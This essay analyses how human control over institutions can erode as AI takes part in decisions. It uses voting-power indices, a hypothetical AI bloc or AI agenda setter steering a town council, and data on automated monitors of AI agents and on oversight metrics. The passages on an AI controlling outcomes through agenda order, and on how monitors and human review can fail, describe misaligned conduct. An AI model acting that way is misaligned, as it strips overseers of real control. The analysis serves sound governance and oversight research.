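If the two systems always vote together, they are in effect one decider with two votes. The three humans can vote in eight ways:

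| Humans in favour | Ways this can happen | Result if the AI systems vote no | Result if they vote yes | Swings for the AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Fails | Fails | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | Fails | Passes | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | Fails | Passes | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | Passes | Passes | 0 |

The AI bloc has 6 swings out of 8, an index of 0.75. Each human has only 2 out of 8, or 0.25. One comes when the AI systems are in favour and both other humans are against, and the other when it is the other way round. Together the four deciders have 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12 swings, so the AI systems' share is

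6 / 12 = 50%,

and each human has a sixth. A human member's chance of changing the result has fallen from 0.375 to 0.25, although nobody has lost a seat.

The Shapley–Shubik index, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik introduced, uses a different count. In this count, the deciders join a proposal's supporters one at a time, and each decider's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which its arrival turns a losing group into a winning one. Four deciders can join in 24 orders. The AI bloc makes the difference when it joins second or third, which happens in 12 orders, so its share is again 50%. Each human makes the difference in 4 orders, so each share is again a sixth. The two indices give the same shares for this council, but they can differ for others.

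Suppose that a third AI system, which always votes with the other two, takes a human member's seat. The bloc now has three of the five votes, so it can pass or block anything, and the two remaining humans never have a swing. With 60% of the seats, the bloc has 100% of the power by either index, which makes it a dictator in the mathematical sense.

Shapley and Shubik's *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) warns that a voting system can conceal a bias in power that its designers never intended. For example, a town that thought it was giving AI systems a large minority of council seats might have given them half the power.

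The two humans might not notice what had happened. Napel shows that a member's chance of being on the winning side is

1/2 + 1/2 × the Penrose–Banzhaf index,

so someone with no power at all still gets their way half the time. This formula assumes that every member votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) points out that it fails under other assumptions. If the humans usually wanted what the AI systems wanted, they would win nearly every vote and still have no influence. The same problem came up with Gilens's data on American policy, where people could get what they wanted by coincidence.

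### How alike are AI systems?

Real AI systems are only partly independent of one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including some older ones such as GPT-4o, to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The answer most of 100 human annotators had chosen counted as correct. The models tended to make the same mistakes. On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine were wrong 51 times, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong less than once.

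Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

The average correlation was about 0.39, so nine judges were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would never bring the number above about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a weaker overlap among ten judges, which were worth about 3.5 independent ones, but changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not get rid of it. A town that bought its two AI members from rival companies might therefore still have something close to a bloc.

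The correlation can be put into the council example. If the three humans vote independently and the two AI systems' votes have a correlation of *r*, each human's chance of having a swing is

(3 − *r*) / 8.

This gives 0.375 when the AI systems are independent and 0.25 when they always agree. With Kohli's 0.39, it gives about 0.33, roughly two-fifths of the way from the first value to the second.

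This is only a rough guide, because Kohli measured shared mistakes on questions with a correct answer, and AI systems might agree more or less often about a budget. People also make overlapping mistakes. Kohli's equivalent figures for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

### Control without a vote

An AI system can also determine the outcome without having a seat. Suppose all five council members are human again and the AI system only arranges the votes. There are three possible budgets. Budget A repairs the pool, B extends the library and C mends the road.

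| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |
| One | C | A | B |

A beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. This is the circle that Condorcet described. If the council compares two budgets and then puts the winner against the third, the order determines the result:

| Result | First vote | Second vote |
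|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C, 4–1 | A beats B, 3–2 |
| B | C beats A, 3–2 | B beats C, 4–1 |
| C | A beats B, 3–2 | C beats A, 3–2 |

The budget that comes last wins, so the AI system can obtain any of the three by choosing the order, even though it has no vote and every minimal coalition is human. The order decides the result even if the system has no preference among them. If it listed the budgets alphabetically, for example, the town would mend its road.

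Members could try to defend themselves by thinking ahead. Suppose the council first compares A with C, and the winner then faces B. The member who likes C best and B least can see that C would lose to B in the second vote, so this member votes for A, which goes on to beat B. But an AI system that expected members to think ahead could choose this order to get A. In this three-way circle, thinking ahead changes which order the system must use for each result, but the system can still get any of the three.

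The political scientist Richard McKelvey published a much more general result in 1976. He showed that when the range of possible policies is rich and voters judge each proposal without thinking about the next, someone who controls the agenda can use circles of this kind to lead a majority to any outcome (explained in Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*). Later work found that voters who think ahead can limit this power if the agenda setter has to fix the order in advance.

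Ali and colleagues show that this protection can disappear if the agenda setter can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. In their example, three voters start with policy *z* and there are three rounds of voting. The agenda setter likes *w* best, then *x*, *y* and *z*. The voters have these preferences:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
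|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| 2 | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| 3 | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

The agenda setter proposes *y*, which beats *z*, then *x*, which beats *y*, and finally *w*, which beats *x*. All three voters prefer *z*, the policy they started with, to *w*. They end up with *w* even if they foresee the later rounds. If they reject *y* in the first round, the agenda setter can still reach *x* in the two rounds left. Two of the three voters prefer *w* to *x*, so they accept *y* even though they know it leads to *w*.

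This works whenever every policy except the agenda setter's favourite can be replaced by one that both the setter and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues find that this condition holds for dividing money, and almost always holds in the standard model of politics when policies vary in three or more ways. It usually fails when they vary in only one or two. A town's yearly budget therefore looks easy for an agenda setter to control, since it divides money among many services and has a deadline.

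The deadline matters because the agenda setter has much less power if the group can reopen the question indefinitely, according to earlier research cited by Ali and colleagues. A right to reconsider a budget at any time might protect the council better than careful voting.

The AI system in the original town example didn't need a circle, because it left the pool out of every draft. A coalition is decisive only over the options it can choose from, so a count of decisive coalitions means little without a list of those options.

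### Can the group act at all?

A council whose members can all block one another might have no dictator and still get nothing done. The sociologist James Coleman studied this problem for legislatures in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968). He used all the possible ways a body's members could vote to calculate the body's power to act and its members' power to start or prevent action. *Voting in the European Union* gives the power to act as the number of coalitions that can pass a proposal divided by the number of possible coalitions.

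Five members can form 2⁵ = 32 coalitions, if the empty one counts. Under majority rule, the winning ones are the 10 groups of three, the 5 groups of four and the full council, so the power to act is

(10 + 5 + 1) / 32 = 16 / 32 = 1/2.

If the council had to be unanimous, only the full council could pass anything, and the power to act would fall to 1/32.

Coleman found that the structure of the United Nations Security Council had nearly immobilised it from the start and that enlarging it made this worse. Under its current rules, a proposal needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from any of the five permanent members. If abstentions are ignored, 848 of the 32,768 possible coalitions (about 2.6%) can pass a proposal.

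Coleman's measure does not show who is in control. If an AI bloc holds three of the council's five seats, half of the possible coalitions include the bloc, so the council's power to act is still 1/2. The measure does help to distinguish machine control from breakdown, because a society steered by machines could have plenty of power to act, while a deadlocked one has very little. But it covers only deadlock caused by voting rules, so it would not detect a court swamped with fake evidence.

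The difference between starting and preventing action matters especially for people's control over AI. In a five-member group that requires unanimity, each member can stop any proposal but can pass one only if the other four agree. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring some human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Such a rule could easily give people the power to prevent action but not to start it.

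Suppose the town keeps its three-seat AI bloc but requires at least one of the two humans to agree to every decision. The bloc now has a swing unless both humans are against, which is 3 ways out of 4. Each human has a swing only when the bloc is in favour and the other human is against, which is 1 way out of 4. The bloc's share of the power falls from 100% to

3 / (3 + 1 + 1) = 60%,

and each human has 20%. That is a real improvement, but the two humans still can't pass anything without the bloc, while the bloc needs only whichever human is easier to persuade. If AI systems already run the buses badly, a right to block changes won't help the humans fix them.

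### RAND's end state

Moon and Boudreaux's model formally defines an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They suggest that an organisation could use this end state as a reference point to monitor how close it is to a loss of human control that it couldn't reverse.

In council votes, the AI bloc with three seats meets this description. But so does a council of five humans that has to be unanimous, because its only minimal coalition is the full council, which can pass anything. In social choice theory, a unique minimal decisive set is called an *oligarchy* (Eisermann 2018, *Arrovian juntas*), and every member has a veto. Oligarchies range from a single dictator to a whole group that decides unanimously.

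| How the council decides | Minimal coalitions | Deciders in each | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five humans | 10 | 3 | Human |
| Unanimity of five humans | 1 | 5 | Human |
| One human decides | 1 | 1 | Human |
| Unanimity of three humans and two AI systems | 1 | 5 | Mixed |
| An AI bloc with three seats decides | 1 | 1 | AI |

All but one of these councils have reached the formal end state, but they have little else in common. Distinguishing them requires the composition and size of their coalitions as well as the number. Composition distinguishes a human dictator from an AI bloc, and size distinguishes a dictator from a group in which everyone has a veto. Moon and Boudreaux include both among their metrics, so their approach can distinguish these cases.

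A large number of coalitions isn't always good for people either. Arrow proved that if a voting rule ranks three or more options in a complete and consistent order, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair only by how voters rank that pair, then one voter is a dictator. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* proves this by showing that a single voter must form a decisive coalition. To avoid a dictator, a group has to give up at least one of these requirements.

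Majority rule doesn't guarantee consistent choices, so the council can choose A over B, B over C and C over A. This could not happen if one member belonged to every winning coalition, because that member would have to hold the same circular preferences. When different coalitions win different votes, no single faction decides everything, but the resulting choices can form a cycle that an agenda setter can exploit.

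It is also doubtful that reaching the end state makes a loss irreversible, since that depends on what "all choices" includes. If the AI bloc decides every budget but residents can change the charter by referendum, they can still remove the AI systems from the council. The bloc is decisive for all choices only if it also decides who sits on the council and how the council votes. Even then, whether people could take control back would depend partly on things the model leaves out, such as whether anyone still knew how to run the waterworks.

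### What the numbers leave out

Power indices describe voting rules. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) explains that the usual reading of the Penrose–Banzhaf index assumes that votes are independent and equally likely to go either way, because the index is meant to ignore what voters want. It is therefore useful for comparing two charters, but not necessarily a good description of what happens in a particular council. Coleman likewise thought that his analysis could help predict how a body would behave but could not do so by itself.

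The counts also treat every decision and every voter's stake as equal. An AI system that settled 99 votes about bus shelters would look far more powerful than one that settled a single vote about taxes. A resident who depends on home care has much more to lose from a cut than a council member who has never used it, but only the council member appears in the calculation. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026), which applies social choice theory to how people could control the development of AI, suggests that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight than others' at different stages, and that people should decide these weights democratically. A weighted count would therefore require a political decision about the weights before anyone could calculate it.

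Informal power is harder to include. Suppose all five council members are human, but two of them always vote as an AI system advises. The system then has 50% of the power, the same as the two-seat AI bloc, without holding any seats. If a third member starts to follow its advice, the system becomes a dictator. Indices calculated from the town's charter would still give each human 20% of the power and the AI system none.

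In principle, this can be fixed by counting a member's vote as the system's if the member always follows its advice. But the voting record, like a low override rate, doesn't show whether the member is following the advice out of habit. The charter also leaves out the company director who can change the budget with a phone call and the residents whose anger at a hearing might save the library.

Much of a society's direction doesn't come from votes. For example, the villages emptied without any council deciding that they should. Counting decisive coalitions requires a list of deciders and a rule for combining their choices, and a labour market or a public debate has neither. Moon and Boudreaux's metrics therefore fit a council or a company board much better than they fit the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

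The calculations also take people's preferences as given. If all five members had stopped wanting the pool because they used the same AI assistant, the council would still have ten all-human coalitions, and each member would still have a fifth of the power.

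## What can be observed in working institutions?

A town's charter shows who is entitled to make decisions, but finding out who actually makes them requires observing the institution at work. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests looking at how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time and space they have to make decisions, and whether an AI system handles one task or many. Moon and Boudreaux also suggest checking whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if it needed to. These indicators matter mainly for how they change over time.

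### What data exist?

Override rates are fairly easy to collect, but a low rate is ambiguous, and it matters who does the overriding. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, which makes Claude. An automated monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month. A second system checked the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, nearly all of them for further automated review. Humans received about 50 cases a week.

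A billion decisions a month is about 226 million a week, so humans received one case for every

226,000,000 / 50 ≈ 4.5 million

decisions. The figure of one in 47,000 looks like an override rate, but a machine did the overriding. Engineers presumably also correct agents during ordinary work, and neither figure includes that.

Many agencies could already measure the time people have for decisions, because case-management software usually records when an official opens and signs a file. An official who signs 480 AI-drafted decisions in an eight-hour day has an average of one minute for each, but the time may be unevenly divided. If 432 of them are routine and take ten seconds each, the official has eight and a half minutes for each of the other 48. The recorded times also don't show whether an official was reading a file or had just left it open.

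The best public data on the scope of AI authority are registers of the algorithms that public bodies use, which the Netherlands and the United Kingdom publish. A register can show that AI is spreading from one task to many. But a program that sorts parking fines and one that drafts a national budget may each get a single entry, so the number of entries doesn't measure how much authority AI has. Registers also omit cases where an official asks a chatbot what to do and doesn't tell anyone.

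Evidence is scarcest on whether people could take decisions back. Moon and Boudreaux say that to do so, an organisation would need to keep its human expertise, its institutional knowledge and its means of deliberating. Occasionally a failure tests this. When the British government dropped its exam-grading algorithm in 2020, it could go back to teachers' assessments because the teachers still knew their pupils. A town could also test this by having people draft one year's budget without the AI system.

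Such a test could easily make a town overconfident. Its staff may have learned to draft budgets before the system arrived, and some of them will soon retire. A town that can manage without one system for a few months also might not manage without all of them at once.

### Agency audits

RAND is developing what Boudreaux calls *agency audits*, which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Developers already assess whether a new model could help with a cyberattack or increase biological risks. Moon and Boudreaux want similar tests for whether AI systems reduce the number of people in decisive coalitions, influence outcomes or shape which options reach people.

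It will be difficult to assess a model's effect on human control before its release. One council might use the model to correct spelling while another uses it to draft every budget, and the effect on council members depends much more on the use than on the model. An audit of a particular council or ministry would be slower but probably more informative.

Auditors also need to be able to show what they found. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR a great deal of access but redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed, so readers know evidence is missing but can't fully check METR's reasoning. A ministry that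 uses a private supplier's system could face the same problem.

### Who could have stopped it?

Real cases don't fit these indicators neatly, so it helps to ask who set the system's aim, who could have stopped the system, and whether anyone did.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, politicians set the aim of preventing fraud. Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* reports that the authorities falsely accused more than 20,000 families. Officials, ministers, parliament and the courts could all have stopped the false accusations, but for years none of them did. A parliamentary inquiry blamed all of them in 2020, and the scandal contributed to the resignation of the whole government in 2021.

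Sorota describes how an official in such a system can become a clerk who seldom overrides the machine, partly because the institution discourages it and partly because the clerk has forgotten how. This is a plausible account of how people stop checking, but it does not show that most Dutch officials had forgotten how to override the machine. Strict repayment rules written by people also did much of the harm.

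The affair is therefore poor evidence that the Netherlands had lost control of its direction. The families had no effective way to contest what was happening to them, but the country could still find out, object and bring down a government. A measure of scope could easily have missed the problem, because the system handled only a small part of the state's work. An indicator of whether people *can* take decisions back would not show that the correction came much too late for many families.

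Observers can learn very little from the title of Albania's AI minister, Diella. Prime Minister Edi Rama announced the appointment in September 2025, with the aim of keeping corruption out of public procurement. He said decisions about tenders would move from the ministries to Diella step by step, so the appointment did not in itself transfer any particular decision. The government did not explain at the time how humans would oversee the system.

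Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, could presumably end the Diella experiment, since he began it. Whether anyone has had to stop Diella depends on what it has decided, and the announcement is evidence only of what the government intended. Better evidence would be a list of tenders showing Diella's choice, the choice officials would have made and the company that got the contract. If Diella only checks paperwork while officials choose the winners, it could have far less influence than a system that ranks every bid but has no ministerial title.

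AI has had a clearer role in writing law. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. The ordinance stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked ChatGPT for the text and did not tell his colleagues where it came from until after the vote. Rosário set the aim, and the other councillors could have rejected or amended the ordinance like any other.

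Measuring only authorship could overstate the loss of control here. AI wrote the entire law, but people have long voted on texts that assistants and lobbyists drafted. It would be more worrying if the draft included policy choices that Rosário had not made and nobody noticed. The councillors' unanimous vote doesn't rule this out.

*The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) examines what could happen when this kind of drafting becomes common in direct democracy, where citizens propose measures themselves. AI makes such measures cheaper and more frequent by automating drafting, helping campaigns mobilise people and personalising persuasion. The article argues that this could erode deliberation and weaken civil society. Voters might have less time to consider each proposal, even though the greater number would look like more public input.

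Mass submissions to public bodies present a similar problem, even without AI. After the 2020 American election, activists flooded local offices with requests for public records. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that places such as Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. The activists set the aim, and the offices had little power to stop them because agencies often have a legal duty to process what people send. With AI, one person could produce a similar flood for almost nothing.

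Officials can reduce the number of requests by demanding more complicated forms or charging for faster handling, but this would also favour people with money and time. An office might then report shorter queues because it had discouraged the residents who most needed to be heard.

Taiwan's vTaiwan platform uses machine learning to analyse thousands of public comments on a proposal and find where people agree and disagree. According to Sorota, the platform makes no policy recommendations and has helped to settle disputes about ride-sharing and digital rights. People still set the aim and make the decision, but they depend on the software to describe public opinion accurately. Someone could check the software's accuracy by asking people to summarise a sample of the comments and comparing their summary with the software's.

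### How acceptable outputs can add up to failure

A consultation can fail even if every comment is honest, polite and relevant, because officials may not have time to read them all.

Suppose an agency has ten officials who can each read 40 comments a day during a 30-day consultation. Together they can read

10 × 40 × 30 = 12,000

comments. If 50,000 arrive, 38,000 go unread. An inspector who checked all 50,000 for false statements or abuse might find none.

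Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, a group led from the University of Toronto, built their account of *sociopolitical risks* around this possibility. They describe a loop in which information passes between people and institutions in three stages: *input* (such as votes, lawsuits and comments), *processing* (how institutions reach decisions) and *feedback* (how they announce and explain the results). An institution can fail because one stage works badly or stops affecting the next.

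They identify seven ways AI could cause such failures and consider how far each depends on *alignment*, the effort to make AI models behave as their developers intend.

| Type of failure | What happens | Role of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people rely on a few similar models, and public debate contains fewer ways of seeing a problem | Current methods contribute to it |
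| Belief reinforcement | Assistants adapt to their users and harden the views they already hold | Current methods contribute to it |
| Congested bureaucracy | Plausible submissions arrive faster than officials can deal with them | Better alignment would not prevent it |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible content is much cheaper to produce than to check and correct | Better alignment would help only a little |
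| Unauditable authority | Citizens and regulators can't reconstruct how somebody reached a decision | Better alignment would help with part of it |
| Normative centralisation | Governments that buy a model also get its developer's values | Current methods contribute to it |
| Power concentration | Institutions depend less on citizens and more on AI suppliers | Better alignment would not prevent it |

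Belief homogenisation can come from individually reasonable answers. Developers train models to be helpful and uncontroversial, which also narrows the range of ideas the models express. If everyone in a town asked a model why the swimming pool was in trouble, and it always described the problem as one of cost, nobody would have received a bad answer, but fewer people might think of the pool as a matter of health or safety. A newspaper's competitors can publicly criticise its misleading framing of an issue, but conversations with AI are private, so other people have less opportunity to notice a slant.

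Unauditable authority has several causes that make one another worse. A court can cross-examine an official about a decision, but nobody can reliably confirm that an AI system's explanation describes how it reached its answer. The system may also make millions of decisions, too many for people to review individually. Trade secrets or contracts can also prevent an investigator from examining it. Better methods for understanding models would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the others.

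*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, an earlier draft of the work by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), describes the central danger as a gap between what a society wants and what its institutions produce, even while those institutions keep functioning. This concept is close to societal subversion, but it also covers mere disruption and cases in which developers, rather than machines, gain influence.

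Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that all seven failures are already visible to some degree, but the examples support this unevenly. Activists produced the Maricopa flood without advanced tools, so it shows that an office's staff can run out of attention, but not that AI is causing this. A stronger example is the fake recording of President Biden's voice that reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters in January 2024 and took investigators in several states to trace. But the recording was deceptive, so it isn't an example of acceptable outputs together causing a failure.

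Another objection is that governing isn't really information processing, a criticism that Schneier on Security's *AI Has a Democracy Problem* makes of a similar model of government. People form their preferences partly by taking part in politics, and officials often change a policy while carrying it out. A council hearing may persuade a resident that she was wrong about the pool, which is hard to describe as processing her input. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues partly allow for this by including how people form and revise their views, and they call the three stages a simplification. But someone who measured only how accurately an institution processed comments could miss the value of the argument at the hearing.

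### "Led" by AI, "steered" by people

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. Running a research company is very different from governing a country, but these companies have detailed records of their work and many people who can analyse them. If they struggle to tell who is in charge, a ministry will probably find it at least as hard.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes several measures, including the share of AI research and development that AI does. The company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

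The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI can automate each. The scale runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works with full autonomy. At level 3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Work can therefore count as led by Claude even if a person chose the task and supervised it. Anthropic found no work at level 5, where an AI system would also identify the problem and put the solution into use.

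Anthropic based its estimate on internal messages and other documents, which its own models rated. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that companies have no standard method for these measurements.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found in October that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's research from end to end. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. According to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), engineers fully delegated 11.9% of proposed code changes to an AI agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. The 88% therefore appears to cover all other changes, whether a person rewrote the whole change or gave the agent one small correction.

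It is tempting to conclude that AI is in charge of 26% of the work at Anthropic and 12% at Google DeepMind. But one imaginary company could produce both figures from the same 100 pieces of work:

| Pieces of work | What happens | Does AI lead? | Does a human steer or contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | An engineer delegates the task completely and checks the result | Yes | No |
| 14 | AI does most of the task, and a supervisor corrects it once | Yes | Yes |
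| 74 | A person directs the AI closely throughout | No | Yes |

By Anthropic's definition, AI leads

12 + 14 = 26%

of the work. By Google DeepMind's, people steer or contribute to

14 + 74 = 88%

of it. This doesn't mean that the two companies are equally automated. Anthropic measured research and development as a whole, while Google DeepMind counted code changes, and the figures come from different months and different methods.

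How much of the work AI writes is a separate measure. The figure in Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) would be consistent with the 88%, because AI can write most of the code while engineers decide what the code should do. Similarly, AI could write three-quarters of a ministry's letters without deciding any of its policies.

These figures don't measure how much difference AI makes. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Most of AI's contribution came from helping researchers rather than working autonomously. AI could therefore change what an organisation achieves while leading fairly little of its work.

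Asking staff doesn't settle the matter either. Google DeepMind's finding drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic report, notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Weeks after Google DeepMind published its report, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited AI self-improvement with speeding up the company's progress, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. The report and Kavukcuoglu may both be right, because the company had released newer models by then. They may also have meant different things by acceleration.

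### Weights, traces and targets

Two organisations that agreed on definitions would still have to decide how much each decision matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do (planning), and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it (execution). If a session had 2 planning decisions and 98 execution decisions, a simple count could show Claude making nearly all of the decisions, even though the person had decided what to build.

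Giving planning more weight would help, but the weighting would sometimes be wrong, because people often learn which decisions were important only after seeing the results. In the Dutch benefits system, choosing which features marked a family as high-risk might have looked like a technical detail, but it had terrible consequences.

Influence is also hard to trace. A minister might give a speech based on an adviser's memo, which relied on a chatbot's summary of a report. The speech and the memo would both have human authors, but neither author might know which ideas came from the chatbot. Measuring the chatbot's influence would require knowing what the minister would have said without it. Researchers can estimate how algorithmic advice affects judges by randomly providing or withholding it across hundreds of cases, but a country passes only one budget a year, which is too few for the same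 kind of experiment.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends using several measures, since each has weaknesses that the others can compensate for. This is sensible for a ministry too, where a falling override rate is more worrying if officials also have less time per case and can no longer do the work themselves.

But several measures can fail together once officials know they are being judged by them. Suppose a ministry requires its staff to override at least 2% of AI recommendations, spend five minutes on each file and have a person sign every decision. An overworked official can meet all three requirements by rejecting two files in every hundred at random, leaving each file open for five minutes and signing every decision. The minimum levels of human participation that Moon and Boudreaux want policymakers to consider could fail in the same way, because a person can be present without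 having any effect.

Unannounced tests with deliberately flawed files are harder for officials to pass without actually checking the files. But they work only while the officials can't recognise the test files and the auditor still understands the work well enough to know which answers are wrong.

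## When is handing decisions to machines a loss and when is it a choice?

If an auditor proved that a council approves its AI-drafted budgets without reading them, that would show that the members had stopped deciding, but not that the town had lost anything it wanted to keep. People hand over decisions all the time. Few voters could set an interest rate or settle a patent dispute, and most are glad somebody else does it.

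### What keeps delegation legitimate?

The Bank of England is a useful example because the terms of its power are unusually explicit. Since 1998 it has set interest rates without asking ministers. The government gives it a target, currently 2% inflation, and the Bank chooses how to meet it. The Bank can't change the target or raise taxes. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in a public letter. Members of parliament can question the Bank's officials, and Parliament could take the power back by repealing the law that granted it.

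Courts work under similar conditions, but their power is harder to take back, since a government usually can't dismiss a judge for ruling against it. People can still appeal, judges publish their reasons, and legislatures can change most of the laws that courts apply, though changing a constitution may take a special majority. So people can keep control of their society's direction even if it takes years to reverse a court's decisions.

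In these cases people give up individual decisions but keep control of the terms on which others make them. An AI system could meet all four conditions (a mandate, limits, review and recall) on paper, but these might not work in practice if the system were much better at the job than its reviewers.

### When the system is better than its reviewers

A mandate carries over to an AI system fairly well if it is narrow. For example, a town can tell a system to keep the water safe at the lowest cost. If the town tells it to run everything well, the system has to work out what "well" means, so it both sets the goals and pursues them. Good performance makes a broad mandate more tempting, because a narrow one seems to waste the system's abilities.

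Limits on a machine's decisions work as long as somebody would notice a breach. A spending cap is easy to check, but a ban on favouring one neighbourhood is harder, because the favouritism might be visible only to someone who understood thousands of small choices.

Review suffers most. Suppose that a system gets 990 out of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, that an official gets 900 right, and that their mistakes are independent. Among the 990 cases the system gets right, the official will disagree with it in 99. Among the 10 it gets wrong, the official will disagree in 9. When they disagree, the system is therefore right in

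99 / (99 + 9) ≈ 92%

of cases. An official who always overrode the system would correct 9 mistakes and make 99 new ones. Conscientious officials would soon learn to defer, and their review would stop affecting the outcome even though nobody had been lazy.

The official's disagreement is still a useful reason to look again, since it narrows 1,000 cases to 108, but somebody has to do the second check. A rival AI system would help only if it made different mistakes, and Kohli's study of nine models suggests that many of the mistakes would be the same. Reviewers can also judge results instead of decisions. Members of parliament can see that inflation is at 6% without understanding the Bank of England's models. But results can take years to arrive, and many public decisions have no measure comparable to the inflation rate.

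The calculation also assumes that every decision has a right answer. An AI system might predict attendance at a swimming pool better than anyone, but whether to keep the pool open depends on how much people value swimming compared with lower taxes. It is hard to say what it would mean for a system to make that choice better than residents do. A budget mixes thousands of forecasts with a few such choices, and a reviewer who defers to the system on the forecasts may not notice the choices.

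Good performance can also make it harder for the town to take decisions back from the system, since each successful year gives it less reason to keep anyone who could do the work without the system.

### The threat of algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), argued that algorithmic systems can make decisions better and still make government less legitimate. He uses *algocracy* to mean a form of government in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions, and so structure and constrain how people can take part in them. He intends the word to be neutral, and it doesn't refer to machines seizing power.

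Danaher adapts David Estlund's argument about *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. The case for epistocracy is that some outcomes are better than others however a society reaches them, and some people are better at recognising the better ones, so those people should make the decisions. Estlund objects that a government owes people reasons they can understand, and experts may be unable to provide them. Danaher thinks people are similarly tempted to hand decisions to algorithms, which are even more likely than experts to be opaque. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in decisions and to understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding.

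He illustrates the process with Amazon's warehouses. Workers used to shelve similar things together, so anyone could learn where to find a book. Under chaotic storage, an algorithm assigns each item to wherever there is space, so very different products end up side by side. This system is faster and wastes less. The workers know its purpose, but they can't find anything unless an algorithm plots their route.

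Danaher thinks the state has to let people examine and challenge the factors behind an algorithm's decisions about them, because it can force them to comply. For example, he doesn't think it is enough to tell audited taxpayers that an algorithm selects people who are likely to be evading tax, even though a taxpayer could accept the audit on that basis. People don't need to understand every detail, but even a moderate understanding is hard to provide when the law protects trade secrets, when a system has learned its rules from data, or when it runs on top of many other algorithms.

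*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights, or of obligations owed to the public. If that is correct, someone accused of tax evasion by an opaque system should presumably ask whether she can still get a fair hearing, rather than whether she can follow the system's reasoning. In practice the two questions may be hard to separate, since it is difficult to answer an accusation without knowing what it is based on.

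Another objection is that people already live under institutions they don't understand. Few citizens could follow a central bank's forecasting model, but economists outside the bank can, and they can tell the public when they think it is wrong. That protection disappears if a machine makes the decisions and nobody outside the organisation running it, or nobody at all, understands how.

### Could losing control be acceptable?

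Danaher himself makes much of the case for algorithmic government, and he doubts that people should simply resist it. Tax agencies are often short of staff, and algorithms can find patterns in financial records that officials would miss. The recovered taxes can pay for public services. Danaher also discusses Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from biased officials, and that a privileged majority may prefer human discretion because it expects officials to favour it. Danaher doesn't fully endorse this argument, because people can build their biases into an algorithm, as the Dutch benefits affair showed.

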